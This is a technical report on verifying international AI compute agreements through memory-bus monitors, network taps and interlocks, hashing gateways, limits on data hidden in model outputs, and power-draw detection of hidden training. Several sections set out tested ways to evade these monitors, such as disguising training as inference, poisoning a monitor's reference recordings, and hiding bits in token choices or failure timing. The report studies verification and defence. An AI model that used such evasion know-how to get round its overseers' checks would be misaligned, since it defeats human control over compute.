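It is hard to choose where to connect the chiplet. If it sits between the compute die and the memory, all the traffic has to pass through it. With eight HBM4 stacks, that means more than 16,000 data wires going in and as many coming out, and every memory access would take longer. Nabeel and colleagues rejected a security chiplet on a passive interposer partly because it would become a bottleneck. Processing the data on the way would also take a lot of computation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that just encrypting an H100's HBM traffic would use about 11% of the chip's computing power.

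If the chiplet sits off to one side, it needs far fewer wires but receives only what the accelerator sends it. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* to an earlier proposal for a security monitor on top of an ordinary processor. That monitor depends on special interfaces inside the processor, which a malicious manufacturer could use to feed it false data. A guarantee chiplet would be worth building only if it could read the memory wires directly, which would require an interposer designed for that purpose.

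### Reading memory over PCIe

State B could avoid changing the package by using direct memory access, which lets one device read another's memory without involving the CPU in each transfer. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, certain network adapters already read and write NVIDIA GPU memory this way, without passing the data through host memory first. Petrie and Aarne's module in a spare PCIe slot would use the same mechanism. Each tray of an NVL72 has eight drive slots, some of which may be empty.

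The accelerator exposes part of its memory as a range of PCIe addresses, which the module reads as if they were ordinary system memory. The accelerator's driver, which runs on State A's server, has to set this up beforehand. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* documentation explains that NVIDIA's driver supplies the address mappings and must also pin the memory, which means keeping the data in place while another device reads it.

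Each request then travels to the accelerator, where the chip's circuits translate the address, fetch the data from HBM and send them back. State B would therefore have to trust the PCIe interface, address translation and memory controller of the chip it wants to check. A trojan could replace the data sent to a monitoring module without disturbing any calculation, because those data have no other purpose. A tap on the memory bus would instead copy data that the accelerator needs for its own work.

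Even if the accelerator reported its memory accurately, State B would get only partial information. Reading 80 gigabytes over PCIe at 128 gigabytes per second takes about 0.6 seconds, and in that time almost 2 terabytes can move between the die and HBM. The module's readings would also show what the memory contains but not which parts the accelerator has read or written in the meantime. If the readings are genuine, they are enough to check whether the weights have changed since last week.

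NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently prevents the module from reading the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU releases the keys to the encrypted PCIe link only after a check of the machine's identity and software. Petrie and Aarne write that the mode also blocks direct memory access by third-party devices, so NVIDIA would have to change it to give the module access. Without that change, State A would have to choose between protecting its model with this mode and letting the module read it.

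### How long it would take

Putting anything inside the package requires a new generation of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years. Based on data from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work, so if work started in December 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the total stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. Slower growth would keep older accelerators useful for longer.

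The redesign of the base die is a natural opportunity to add a monitor, but it may come too soon. TrendForce expects NVIDIA to switch to custom HBM4E between the second half of 2027 and 2028. Two rival states would have little time to agree on a monitor, have it reviewed and get it into those designs, so a later generation is more realistic. Active interposers are further off, since the published security designs are simulations with small general-purpose cores. Williams and colleagues leave support for UCIe, an open standard for linking chiplets, to future work.

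A module outside the package could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. This option is the fastest, but it also relies most on what the accelerator reports about its own memory.

### Work that never reaches memory

None of these monitors would detect a calculation that stays in the compute die's registers and caches. State A could exploit this most easily by serving 100 undeclared users alongside 100 declared ones, since the chip can fetch each block of weights once for all 200. Long conversations would partly reveal the undeclared users, because the intermediate results stored for each conversation take up space in HBM.

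Computing inside memory is attracting growing interest and could create another blind spot. *AMMA* describes designs that put arithmetic units on the memory dies, so data need not reach the base die. So far, these units can do only simple operations. Duy and Lee see keeping sensitive work inside the memory device as an advantage, because an eavesdropper on the bus learns nothing about it. For the same reason, State B would learn nothing about that work by monitoring the bus.

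A single accelerator cannot train a large model entirely on its die. An H100 has a 50-megabyte level-2 cache, which at 16 bytes per weight is enough to train a model with about 3 million weights. The caches of State A's 100,000 accelerators, however, could together hold about 300 billion weights if they held nothing else. Such a run would be very inefficient, and each accelerator would have to exchange intermediate results with others constantly. A monitor on the memory bus could miss the run, but the traffic would be visible on the links between the chips.

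## Watching the links between accelerators

Developers split a large model across many accelerators because one chip is too slow and has too little memory. The chips must constantly exchange data over cables that State B can reach more easily than the wires inside a package. How much State B learns depends on which cables it monitors and how well it can predict the data they should carry.

### Why the chips exchange data

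When a model is split across several chips, each chip computes its share of a layer and passes on the intermediate results, in both training and inference. In training, copies of the model that work on different examples also have to combine their gradients. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per gradient, the gradients come to 200 gigabytes per cycle. In inference, some data centres process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, so they have to move the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results for each conversation, between the groups.

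Far less traffic leaves the building than passes between accelerators. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya gives the example of a unit of 256 H100s serving a chatbot. The unit generates about 385,000 tokens per second, which, with about 250 bytes of formatting per token, comes to less than 1 gigabit per second. Its links to other units can carry about 205,000 gigabits per second.

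Regular bursts of gradients would suggest to State B that the accelerators are training a model, but State B could learn much more from the contents of the traffic. Cankaya points out that a block of gradients depends on the exact examples used to compute it, and that a piece of key-value cache can identify a conversation of tens of thousands of tokens. Because such data is effectively unique, State B could check whether the declared workload would have produced it.

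A cruder option is to make the links too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection that is fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack of about 100 H100-class chips needs roughly 20 kilobytes per second for text inference, and considers a limit of 100 kilobytes per second. At that speed, sending the 200 gigabytes of gradients for a single cycle would take 23 days. The limit would suit only text, because image generation produces far more data.

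According to the essay, speed limits would probably not be enough. Some training methods exchange data much less often, and reinforcement learning needs little communication because most of it is inference. State B would therefore also have to check the contents of the permitted traffic.

### Taps and interlocks

On optical fibre, a passive tap can be a glass splitter that diverts 5% or 10% of the light to State B's equipment. The rest continues to its destination with no added delay. The splitter contains no processor, and State B cannot use it to insert data into State A's training run.

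An interlock is the only path for data into or out of the accelerator, so it can block traffic as well as record it. Petrie and Aarne favour this approach because State B does not need to know the accelerator's internal design. A single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, but the data moving between accelerators show how their work fits together.

The interlock can also control which accelerators work together. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, State A first declares which chips will exchange data. The module at each chip asks an outside authority for approval and for the public keys of the chips on its list. The module then generates a random session key, encrypts that key so that only the approved modules can read it, and uses the key to encrypt everything its accelerator sends. An accelerator not on the list may receive the data but cannot read it. State B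 would therefore know the size of every cluster without seeing the data.

Each module uses one session key for all its recipients, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one module can read messages from every module that sends to it and forge messages in their names.

An interlock is also harder to build than a tap. It has to keep up with the accelerator, and a faster generation of chips may require a new interlock. An interlock that fails cuts off the accelerator. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit can earn $100,000 a day from inference, so State A would insist on very reliable devices at its outside connections.

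### Replacing the network card

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for an interlock that someone other than the chip's manufacturer could add. The card already handles an accelerator's traffic to other racks. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 processes up to 100 gigabytes per second, has programmable processors and can encrypt data as it passes through. Amazon already replaces the network cards in NVL72 racks with its own and uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers. However, State A's cloud companies may have similar systems for managing their networks, which they would have to rebuild around State B's card.

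The chips in an NVL72 can exchange data over NVLink without going through a network card. The card can therefore serve as an interlock only if State B treats the whole rack as the black box, seals it, and also covers its storage and management connections.

### What encryption would cost

An interlock that encrypts all traffic needs a lot of computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much by comparing the work with the capacity of an H100, which can do 1,980 trillion simple 8-bit operations per second. The standard cipher AES-256 applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Authentication, which lets the recipient detect changes, adds about 25 more, for a total of about 75 operations per byte.

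| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 GB | 225 trillion | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB | 68 trillion | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB | 10 trillion | 0.5% |

(The paper prints the HBM rate in its PCIe calculation by mistake, but 128 gigabytes per second gives the stated result.)

These order-of-magnitude estimates suggest that encryption is practical at the outer links, where network cards already do it with dedicated circuits, but computationally demanding close to the chip. A module without enough computing power to process all the traffic could still authenticate a random sample of it, with a small fraction of the computation.

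### Copper, fibre and the inside of a rack

Data centres use copper cables for distances of up to three to five metres and optical fibre for longer ones. Most links inside a rack are therefore copper, which a splitter cannot tap. A device has to receive the electrical signal, reconstruct the bits and send them on. Cankaya describes two ways of doing this:

- The manufacturer could change the switch chips that connect the accelerators, so that they copy a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port. This would not slow the traffic, but if State B distrusts NVIDIA, it would have to trust a switch that NVIDIA designed.
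- A technician could insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up a weakened signal, into each cable. Other companies make retimers, but current ones add about 60 nanoseconds each time a signal passes through, and their makers would have to add an output for the copied data.

Cankaya expects either to be costly and to need at least a year before production could start.

Some optical links are also difficult to monitor. Single-mode fibre, whose core is so narrow that light can take only one path through it, usually has enough light to spare for a splitter. Multimode fibre, a cheaper type for short distances, has much less, and Cankaya does not expect the diverted light to be strong enough to read. Replacing the optical parts at one level of the network would add about 1% to the data centre's total cost, or 0.1% if the buyer ordered suitable parts from the start. Even on single-mode fibre, a splitter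 would make some links fail more often, because ageing lasers have little light to spare.

Google connects more than 9,000 of its own accelerators, called TPUs, into a pod. The optical links inside a pod send light in both directions through one fibre, which makes them unusually hard to split. If State B tapped only the links between pods, State A could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any gradients crossing a tap.

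Copper networks are growing as well. NVIDIA's planned NVL576 would have about 150 terabytes of memory, enough at 16 bytes per weight to train a model with about 9 trillion weights. Cankaya thinks one such system could train an early-2026 frontier model. The training might take a long time, because each of the system's 576 GPUs would have to do the work of 28 H100s to match the 16,000 that Meta used for Llama 3.

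### Sampling the traffic between racks

State B cannot store everything that passes between large groups of accelerators, so Cankaya proposes to tap every link but read only one at a time. Splitters on all the fibres lead to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen fibre to a processor. The processor records a short piece of traffic and the time, and the switch then moves to another fibre. State A doesn't know which link State B is reading, so it cannot confine its undeclared traffic to the others.

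A sample is useful only if State B can tell what it should contain. State A would therefore label each transfer with the job, model layer and training step. State B could later rerun that small part of the declared work and compare the results. Recording 0.01% of a 256-chip unit's traffic to other units would require about $25,000 of equipment, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

Taps on the links to storage would show which datasets and weights the accelerators load and when they save a copy of a model. Cankaya estimates that fingerprinting all of this traffic would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's total cost. These taps could reveal that State A has loaded an undeclared model, but not that it is using a declared one for undeclared work.

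Encryption may interfere with checking the recorded traffic. If State A's servers hold the keys, State A can save them and give State B the keys for the samples it selects. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, however, State A might not have the keys to its own recorded traffic. According to Cankaya, Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators do not encrypt the links between chips.

### Fingerprinting everything that leaves

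At the edge of the data centre, State B can cover all the traffic. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed sits just inside the point where encryption from the internet ends, and every connection between the accelerators and the outside world has to pass through it. It works as follows:

1. State A and State B each provide a random number generator. Each generator commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither state controls the result.
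2. When a data packet arrives, the gateway uses these numbers to overwrite parts of the header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. It also holds packets back and releases them on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, State A could hide messages in the headers or in the pauses between packets.
3. A processor that State B trusts computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets. It sends only the hash to State B, over a separate fibre.
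4. A splitter on that fibre gives State A a copy. State A has the original data, so it can recompute the hash and confirm that State B is receiving nothing else. State A also controls the timing of the hashes, so that the processor cannot signal to State B through delays.
5. State A stores the original data and an index. If a hash covers 150 packets with one token each, for example, the index might list all 120 tokens of one answer and the first 30 of the next.
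6. Later, State B picks hashes at random. State A has to submit the matching prompts and answers to a protected facility, which checks them against the hash and reruns the declared work. State B learns whether they match but does not see the data.

The hash acts as a commitment. State B cannot recover the data from the hash, and State A cannot later find different data with the same hash. State A therefore has to decide what to send before it knows which records State B will check.

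State B might still guess the contents of a very short record from its hash. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, State B could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess sequences of up to about seven meaningful tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time prevents this by making each record too long to guess.

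Storage would be affordable. For 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, State A would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard disks worth about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. State B would receive 200 petabytes of hashes a year with one hash per token, but only about 1.3 petabytes with one hash per 150 tokens.

The gateway exists only as a design, and nobody has yet tested the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues argue that its parts are already in use elsewhere, for example in the devices stock exchanges use to record trades.

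### How much can be hidden in the answers

The gateway cannot rewrite the answers themselves, so State A could hide the results of undeclared work in them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a way to limit how much State A could hide. Its interlock records commitments to all the traffic. State B then picks outputs at random and asks State A to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the outputs can contain.

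The limit follows from a counting argument. If the permitted computation produces an output with probability q, the surprise of that output is −log₂ q bits. An output with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a certain output has none. Suppose State B accepts only outputs with a surprise of at most B bits. Each acceptable output then has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴮ. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2ᴮ acceptable outputs. State A can send a hidden message only by choosing among them, which conveys at most B bits.

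The surprise of a text is the sum of the surprises of its tokens, so State B can work in bits per token. Without any check, State A could choose each token freely from a vocabulary of 152,000, which would give it log₂ 152,000, or about 17.2, bits per token.

If State B knows the declared model, it can calculate how likely each token was. But chatbots pick partly at random among the likely tokens, and State A could hide its message in those choices. Assuming, for example, an average surprise of 1 bit per token, a 1,000-token answer could hide 1,000 bits.

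State B can remove most of this freedom because the model's random choices are computed from a number called the seed, and the same seed should produce the same choices again. State A must not be free to choose the seed for each answer, or it could try many seeds until an answer carried its message. Small rounding differences remain because accelerators do not always add numbers in the same order, but more than 98% of tokens still match, according to a forum summary by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. If State B expects the predicted token 98% of the time and one particular alternative 2% of the time, the average surprise is about 0.14 bits per token.

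Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured this leftover freedom on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They were concerned about a thief who has taken over a company's servers, but the problem is the same. They reran the inference with the known seed and estimated how likely rounding differences were to produce each token. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token.

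State A's 100,000 accelerators could produce about 17 trillion tokens a day at 2,000 tokens per second each. The table shows the most they could hide if every answer were used for hiding.

| What State B can predict | Hidden bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time to send out a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2 | 37 TB | 39 minutes |
| How likely each token was | 1 (assumed) | 2.2 TB | 11 hours |
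| The choices too, except for rounding | 0.1 | 216 GB | 4.6 days |
| All but 0.01% of the maximum | 0.0017 | 3.7 GB | 9 months |

The third row is a large improvement, but not enough for an agreement that has to last for years. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers the level in the last row necessary to slow training on its own, because State A could send out only its most valuable hidden results.

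State B could do this by eliminating the rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common inference software already gives identical results when an auditor has the right information about the original run. Cankaya and colleagues list what State A would have to log, including the software version and which requests the chip processed together. They add that DeepSeek has published software whose results do not depend on which requests are processed together.

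With exact replay, a single mismatch would be evidence of cheating. State A could then only hide data in a few answers and hope that State B did not challenge them. Cankaya and colleagues give the chance of detection as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the share of false records and k is the number of challenges. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre is.

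At that share, State A would need 27 days to send out a 1-terabyte model, so State B would have to make about 120 challenges a day. Going more slowly wouldn't help State A, because using a tenth as many answers would take ten times as long and expose it to ten times as many challenges. Smaller files are harder to catch. At 120 challenges a day, State B would have only a 0.3% chance of catching a 1-gigabyte file, and it would need about 120,000 a day to reach 96%. At 150 tokens each, that is 18 million tokens, which one accelerator produces in two and a half hours. Exact replay would take more computation, because it may also have to repeat the other requests that the chip handled at the same time.

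State A would want to keep its model secret during these checks. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests that State A could rerun the work inside an enclosure that State B controls, or State B could rerun it inside one that State A controls. State A could also provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else. Rinberg and colleagues note that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models of the Llama 2 generation.

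This approach suits inference better than training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that a model's answer depends only on fixed weights, fixed code and a fairly short input, so State B can reproduce it with little compute. The paper argues that frontier training necessarily lacks this property, because the result of a training run depends on every earlier step.

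### What the links cannot show

Even with a gateway at the edge of the data centre, State A could train a forbidden model, keep it on disks in the building, and either carry the disks out or wait for the agreement to end. State B would need inspectors to check or destroy every storage device before it leaves, and State A could still use the model as soon as it expelled the inspectors.

Some valuable results fit in a few bits. If State A secretly compared 1,000 ways of training a model, it could report the best one in 10 bits. Cankaya and colleagues concede that blocking every bit is probably impossible. They calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 hardware failures a day, and that fake failures at this rate could carry about 1,000 bits a day through the timing of interrupted answers. Reports on temperatures or fan speeds could also carry hidden data, because State B cannot predict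 them by rerunning the work, so the agreement would have to limit how many of these reports State A may send.

The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave. Naci Cankaya reviewed experiments in which researchers sent data from isolated computers using radio signals from the computers' memory. The fastest reached about 1,000 bits per second at three metres, or about 11 megabytes a day, and jamming would reduce this. Connections between State A's own data centres carry far more. A commenter on a forum post by Cankaya suggested monitoring all the sites and requiring every hash of outgoing data at one site to match a hash of incoming data at another. Data sent to an undeclared site would then have no matching hash.

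Taps at the outer links also cannot measure how much a group of chips computes. A rack that trains a small model over its internal copper links may send nothing unusual to the rest of the data centre for weeks, and neither may a single accelerator that fits all its work into its own memory. If producing the declared answers leaves the chips partly idle, State A can use the spare time for undeclared work, and the traffic outside will look the same.

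## Identifying workloads from power draw and heat

Training draws current even when it leaves no trace on the outer links, and State B can measure that current with a sensor around the supply cable, without opening the accelerator. In two studies from late 2026, readings from such a sensor were usually enough to tell training from inference, even when the researchers had deliberately disguised the training.

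### How a program shapes the current

A transistor uses much of its energy when it switches, because it then charges or discharges the wires and transistors connected to it. For a whole chip, the power this takes is roughly

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the chip's total capacitance (the charge its circuits hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle. The designers fix C, the chip's power management adjusts V and f, and the program largely determines α. A matrix multiplication keeps a great many arithmetic circuits switching, whereas a program that is waiting for memory leaves most of them still. The numbers being multiplied also have a small effect, as Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, explain.

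Power draw is enough to identify a program reliably on a simple chip. *HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the power draw of a small FPGA to distinguish five of its states without error. Workloads on an accelerator are harder to identify because thousands of calculations contribute to the same current at once.

Training produces a repeating pattern in the current that is still visible despite this mixing. In the forward and backward passes, the chip uses each weight it fetches for many calculations, so the arithmetic units stay busy. The optimizer update needs only a few operations per weight but moves a lot of data. In the earlier example with 4 billion weights, moving that data takes an H100 at least 37 milliseconds. The arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for HBM, so the current dips. This dip recurs with every training step, and inference has no optimizer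 update to cause it.

### From a coil to a verdict

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this rhythm in the supply current of one NVIDIA H200, a later version of the H100. They put a Rogowski coil around the positive wires of its supply cable. A change in the current changes the magnetic field around the wires, which induces a voltage in the coil.

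A steady current induces no voltage, however. The coil responded to frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, so it recorded fluctuations in the current but not its average level. State B would need another type of sensor to measure total energy.

Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million samples per second for five seconds at a time. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that AI work can change a GPU's power draw in under a millisecond, which NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool samples much too slowly to capture. But 10 million samples per second was far more than necessary. More than 98% of the signal's power was below 20 kHz, and keeping only one sample in 256 reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 94.6%.

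They made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training:

- Full fine-tuning updates all the weights.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small add-on.
- Gradient accumulation processes several batches of examples before each update.

The other 250 recordings covered 25 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting and copying data, and included an idle GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded every combination ten times and reloaded the AI model each time.

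The software reduces each recording to 30 numbers. Twenty-two describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies, and the other eight describe the rhythm, for example how often a pattern repeats and how much of the time the signal is quiet. None depends on the signal's absolute strength, so making the whole trace weaker or stronger would not change the result.

Two random forests then classify the recording. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the numbers. The first forest distinguishes AI work from other work, and the second distinguishes training from inference.

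Gargiulo and Kulp tested the forests only on AI models absent from the training data, and the forests' labels were correct 97% of the time. Labeling everything as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

This is a strong result for such a simple sensor, but the test was easier than State B's task in one respect, because the inference recordings contained only forward passes over prompts. They left out token-by-token generation, which is limited by memory speed and so loads the chip quite differently.

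97% accuracy per recording would also be too low for State B to act on single verdicts. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a 3% error rate would produce about 500 wrong labels per accelerator per day. State B would have to wait for the same verdict several times in a row before acting.

### Training in disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to make training look like inference. They tested four disguises on all 17 models: splitting up the optimizer update, slowing the run down, mixing training with decoy inference, and mixing LoRA training with decoy inference. These tests added 680 recordings.

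The table shows how often three versions of the detector recognised the disguised training. The first version was trained only on ordinary recordings. The second was also trained on the three disguises not used in the test. The third was trained on all four disguises, but excluding recordings of the AI model used in the test. The ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Ordinary recordings only | New disguise | New AI model |
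|---|---|---|---|
| Split optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slower run | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

LoRA mixed with inference is the hardest to detect because the optimizer update takes up only about 1% of the five-second recording. Most of the 30 numbers describe the whole recording, so such a short event hardly changes them.

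The added rule searches every recording that the forests have labelled as inference for a short dip. It measures

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) ÷ (median of the whole recording)

where both values describe the strength of the fluctuations. The depth is close to 0 if the chip works evenly throughout. In the recordings of LoRA mixed with inference it was typically about 0.68, which means that the signal fell to about a third of its usual strength. The rule also checks that the dip consists mainly of low frequencies, because an idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise.

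Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings used for calibration, but it did add some on recordings they had held out. The rule was also designed to catch this particular disguise, so the figure of at least 98% is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a different one.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%, compared with openly fine-tuning the same model. A disguised run would therefore take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, giving State B more time to notice it. LoRA also restricts what State A can do, because it changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters and is better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a new one.

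Longer observation helps less than it would if each window gave an independent chance of detection, because the detection rate varies a lot between AI models. A detector that misses a model in one window will probably miss it in the next. With an independent 48% chance of catching the training in every window, the detector would almost certainly succeed within a minute.

### Learning only the declared work

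Gargiulo and Kulp's detector learns to recognize training, so State B has to anticipate how State A might disguise it. Kimpson tested the opposite approach, called a signature check, which learns to recognize the declared work and flags everything else. It needs no examples of training.

The experiment also used a single H200 with a Rogowski coil, but the recordings were continuous and totalled 23.4 hours. The declared work was generating tokens, processing prompts and idling. The prohibited work was training, both open and disguised in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, making its timing irregular, adding padding, and lowering the power limit. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million weights.

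The signature check works as follows:

1. State B records the declared work and divides the recording into five-second windows, each reduced to 25 numbers similar to those of Gargiulo and Kulp.
2. An isolation forest learns from these examples. It splits the data repeatedly at random, and a window that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a high score.
3. State B scores a second set of recordings of declared work and sets the threshold so that 5% of these windows are above it.
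4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training. Kimpson then ran it over a full test day, on which periods of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes were hidden among declared inference. The check detected all 188 periods that Kimpson counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. All 188 periods alternated with inference, so the test day did not cover the other disguises.

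The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the accelerator was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The check raised no false alarms while the accelerator was generating tokens, but that lasted only about 28 minutes. Kimpson calculates that the true rate of false alarms during token generation could still be as high as 6.3 per hour.

A much lower rate would still be a problem in State A's data centre. One false alarm per accelerator every 8.8 hours would add up to about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 accelerators. State B could choose to respond only when many accelerators raised alarms together, since a large hidden run would occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. But a harmless software update might also set off thousands of alarms at once.

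### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends on one set of recordings to train the forest and another to set the threshold. Kimpson deliberately made mistakes in each. Some of these mistakes caused constant alarms during declared work, while others made the monitor miss hidden training with no sign that anything was wrong.

| Recordings | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
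|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | all 188 periods found | one alarm in 8.8 hours | none |
| Idle and prompt processing missing from both sets | flagged, but an alarm was usually already on | in alarm for 99.97% of idle time | loud |
| The same examples, but idle included when setting the threshold | all 188 periods missed | no alarms | silent |
| 90 seconds of training among the threshold recordings | the best-hidden run missed | fewer flags than before | silent |
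| Training as 7% of the examples | full fine-tuning missed, LoRA still flagged | no additional flags | silent |

Suppose State B's inspectors forget to record the idle state. Idling then looks nothing like the recorded examples, so it gets a high score, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever State A's accelerators are idle. This makes the monitor useless, but State B knows that and can fix it by recording the idle state.

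If the inspectors leave idling out of the examples but include it when they set the threshold, idling still gets high scores, but these now raise the threshold above the scores of both idling and hidden training.

State A could achieve a similar effect by training while State B makes its recordings. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, so once training makes up 5% of those windows, the threshold falls within the range of training scores. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold was enough to hide one run completely. Including training in the examples the forest learns from has a different effect, because the forest then learns to treat training as normal.

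State B can test for silent failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The monitor with the idle mistake flagged only 0.17% of windows of such training, so a single test would expose it. The same test would not have caught the 90 seconds of training among the threshold recordings, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training, so the test has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does.

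State B therefore has to be sure what the accelerator is doing during the recording, while State A controls its software. Rerunning the declared work would confirm that the accelerator did that work, but not that it did nothing else. Kimpson likens this problem to nuclear warhead verification, in which inspectors compare each warhead with a reference warhead and the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine.

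The inspectors would also have to return several times to record references on different days. References from about four minutes of token generation on one day caused false alarms for 29% of the same work on other days. Using recordings from several days avoided most of these false alarms.

### Learning what is forbidden or what is declared

Kimpson also trained a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's type on the new recordings, which allows a fairly direct comparison with the signature check. Both methods found all 188 periods of hidden training. In the 28 minutes of token generation, the classifier raised three false alarms and the signature check raised none, but 28 minutes is too short to rank them. The classifier's worst result was 76%, on a run with irregular timing, which its training examples didn't include.

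These conditions favoured the classifier, because it had learned from the same accelerator it monitored. Kimpson also trained two versions on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. The version that learned from examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training ran beside inference, but it labelled every window of declared prompt processing as training. The version that learned without those examples mislabelled 2.4% of the windows but missed one of the three runs entirely. Differences between the two measurement set-ups may explain part of this, but State B could not have known in advance how each version would fail.

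The signature check avoids this problem, but its margin is narrower than its detection rates suggest. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.68 for declared work, and from 0.66 to 0.71 for hidden training, open training and work unrelated to AI. Kimpson also did not test LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect.

An alarm from the classifier means that the work looks like training, while one from the signature check means only that the work does not look like what State A declared. When Kimpson ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the classifier raised no alarm. If the agreement requires State A to declare everything, the signature check's alarms were correct. But if State A's engineers often run small undeclared jobs, State B would have to investigate many such alarms.

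The signature check therefore best suits a data centre that serves a few models with stable software. If State A constantly changes its models and programs, State B would have to keep making new recordings, and Kimpson did not measure how that work would grow. A classifier would need fewer visits, but State B would have to guess more about how State A might disguise its workloads. State B could run both on the same coil's data, since neither needs much computing power.

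### From one cable to a whole building

Both coil studies used a single H200 accelerator and AI models that were small by frontier standards. Frontier training uses thousands of accelerators, and neither study measured how the exchange of gradients between them affects the current. The coil also did not measure the current that reaches the card through its PCIe slot. In these tests, State A could change only the software. An accelerator with altered circuits might be able to imitate the current of declared work, but neither study tested this.

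A meter on the building's power supply would measure all the accelerators together. In a large training run, the accelerators all compute, then all wait while they exchange gradients, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this effect and designed a detector for it in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

The rhythm drifts because every training step has to wait for the slowest accelerator, so the detector adapts a method from sonar. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then picks one frequency per frame to form the path with the highest score. A path gains points for strong fluctuations and loses points for every jump in frequency. Training produces strong fluctuations at a frequency that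 changes slowly, so its path scores high. Power fluctuates just as much during inference, but the frequencies keep changing, so the path scores lower.

When no one tried to disguise the training runs, the detector found at least 96% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs only two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The detection rate of a simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 Hz.

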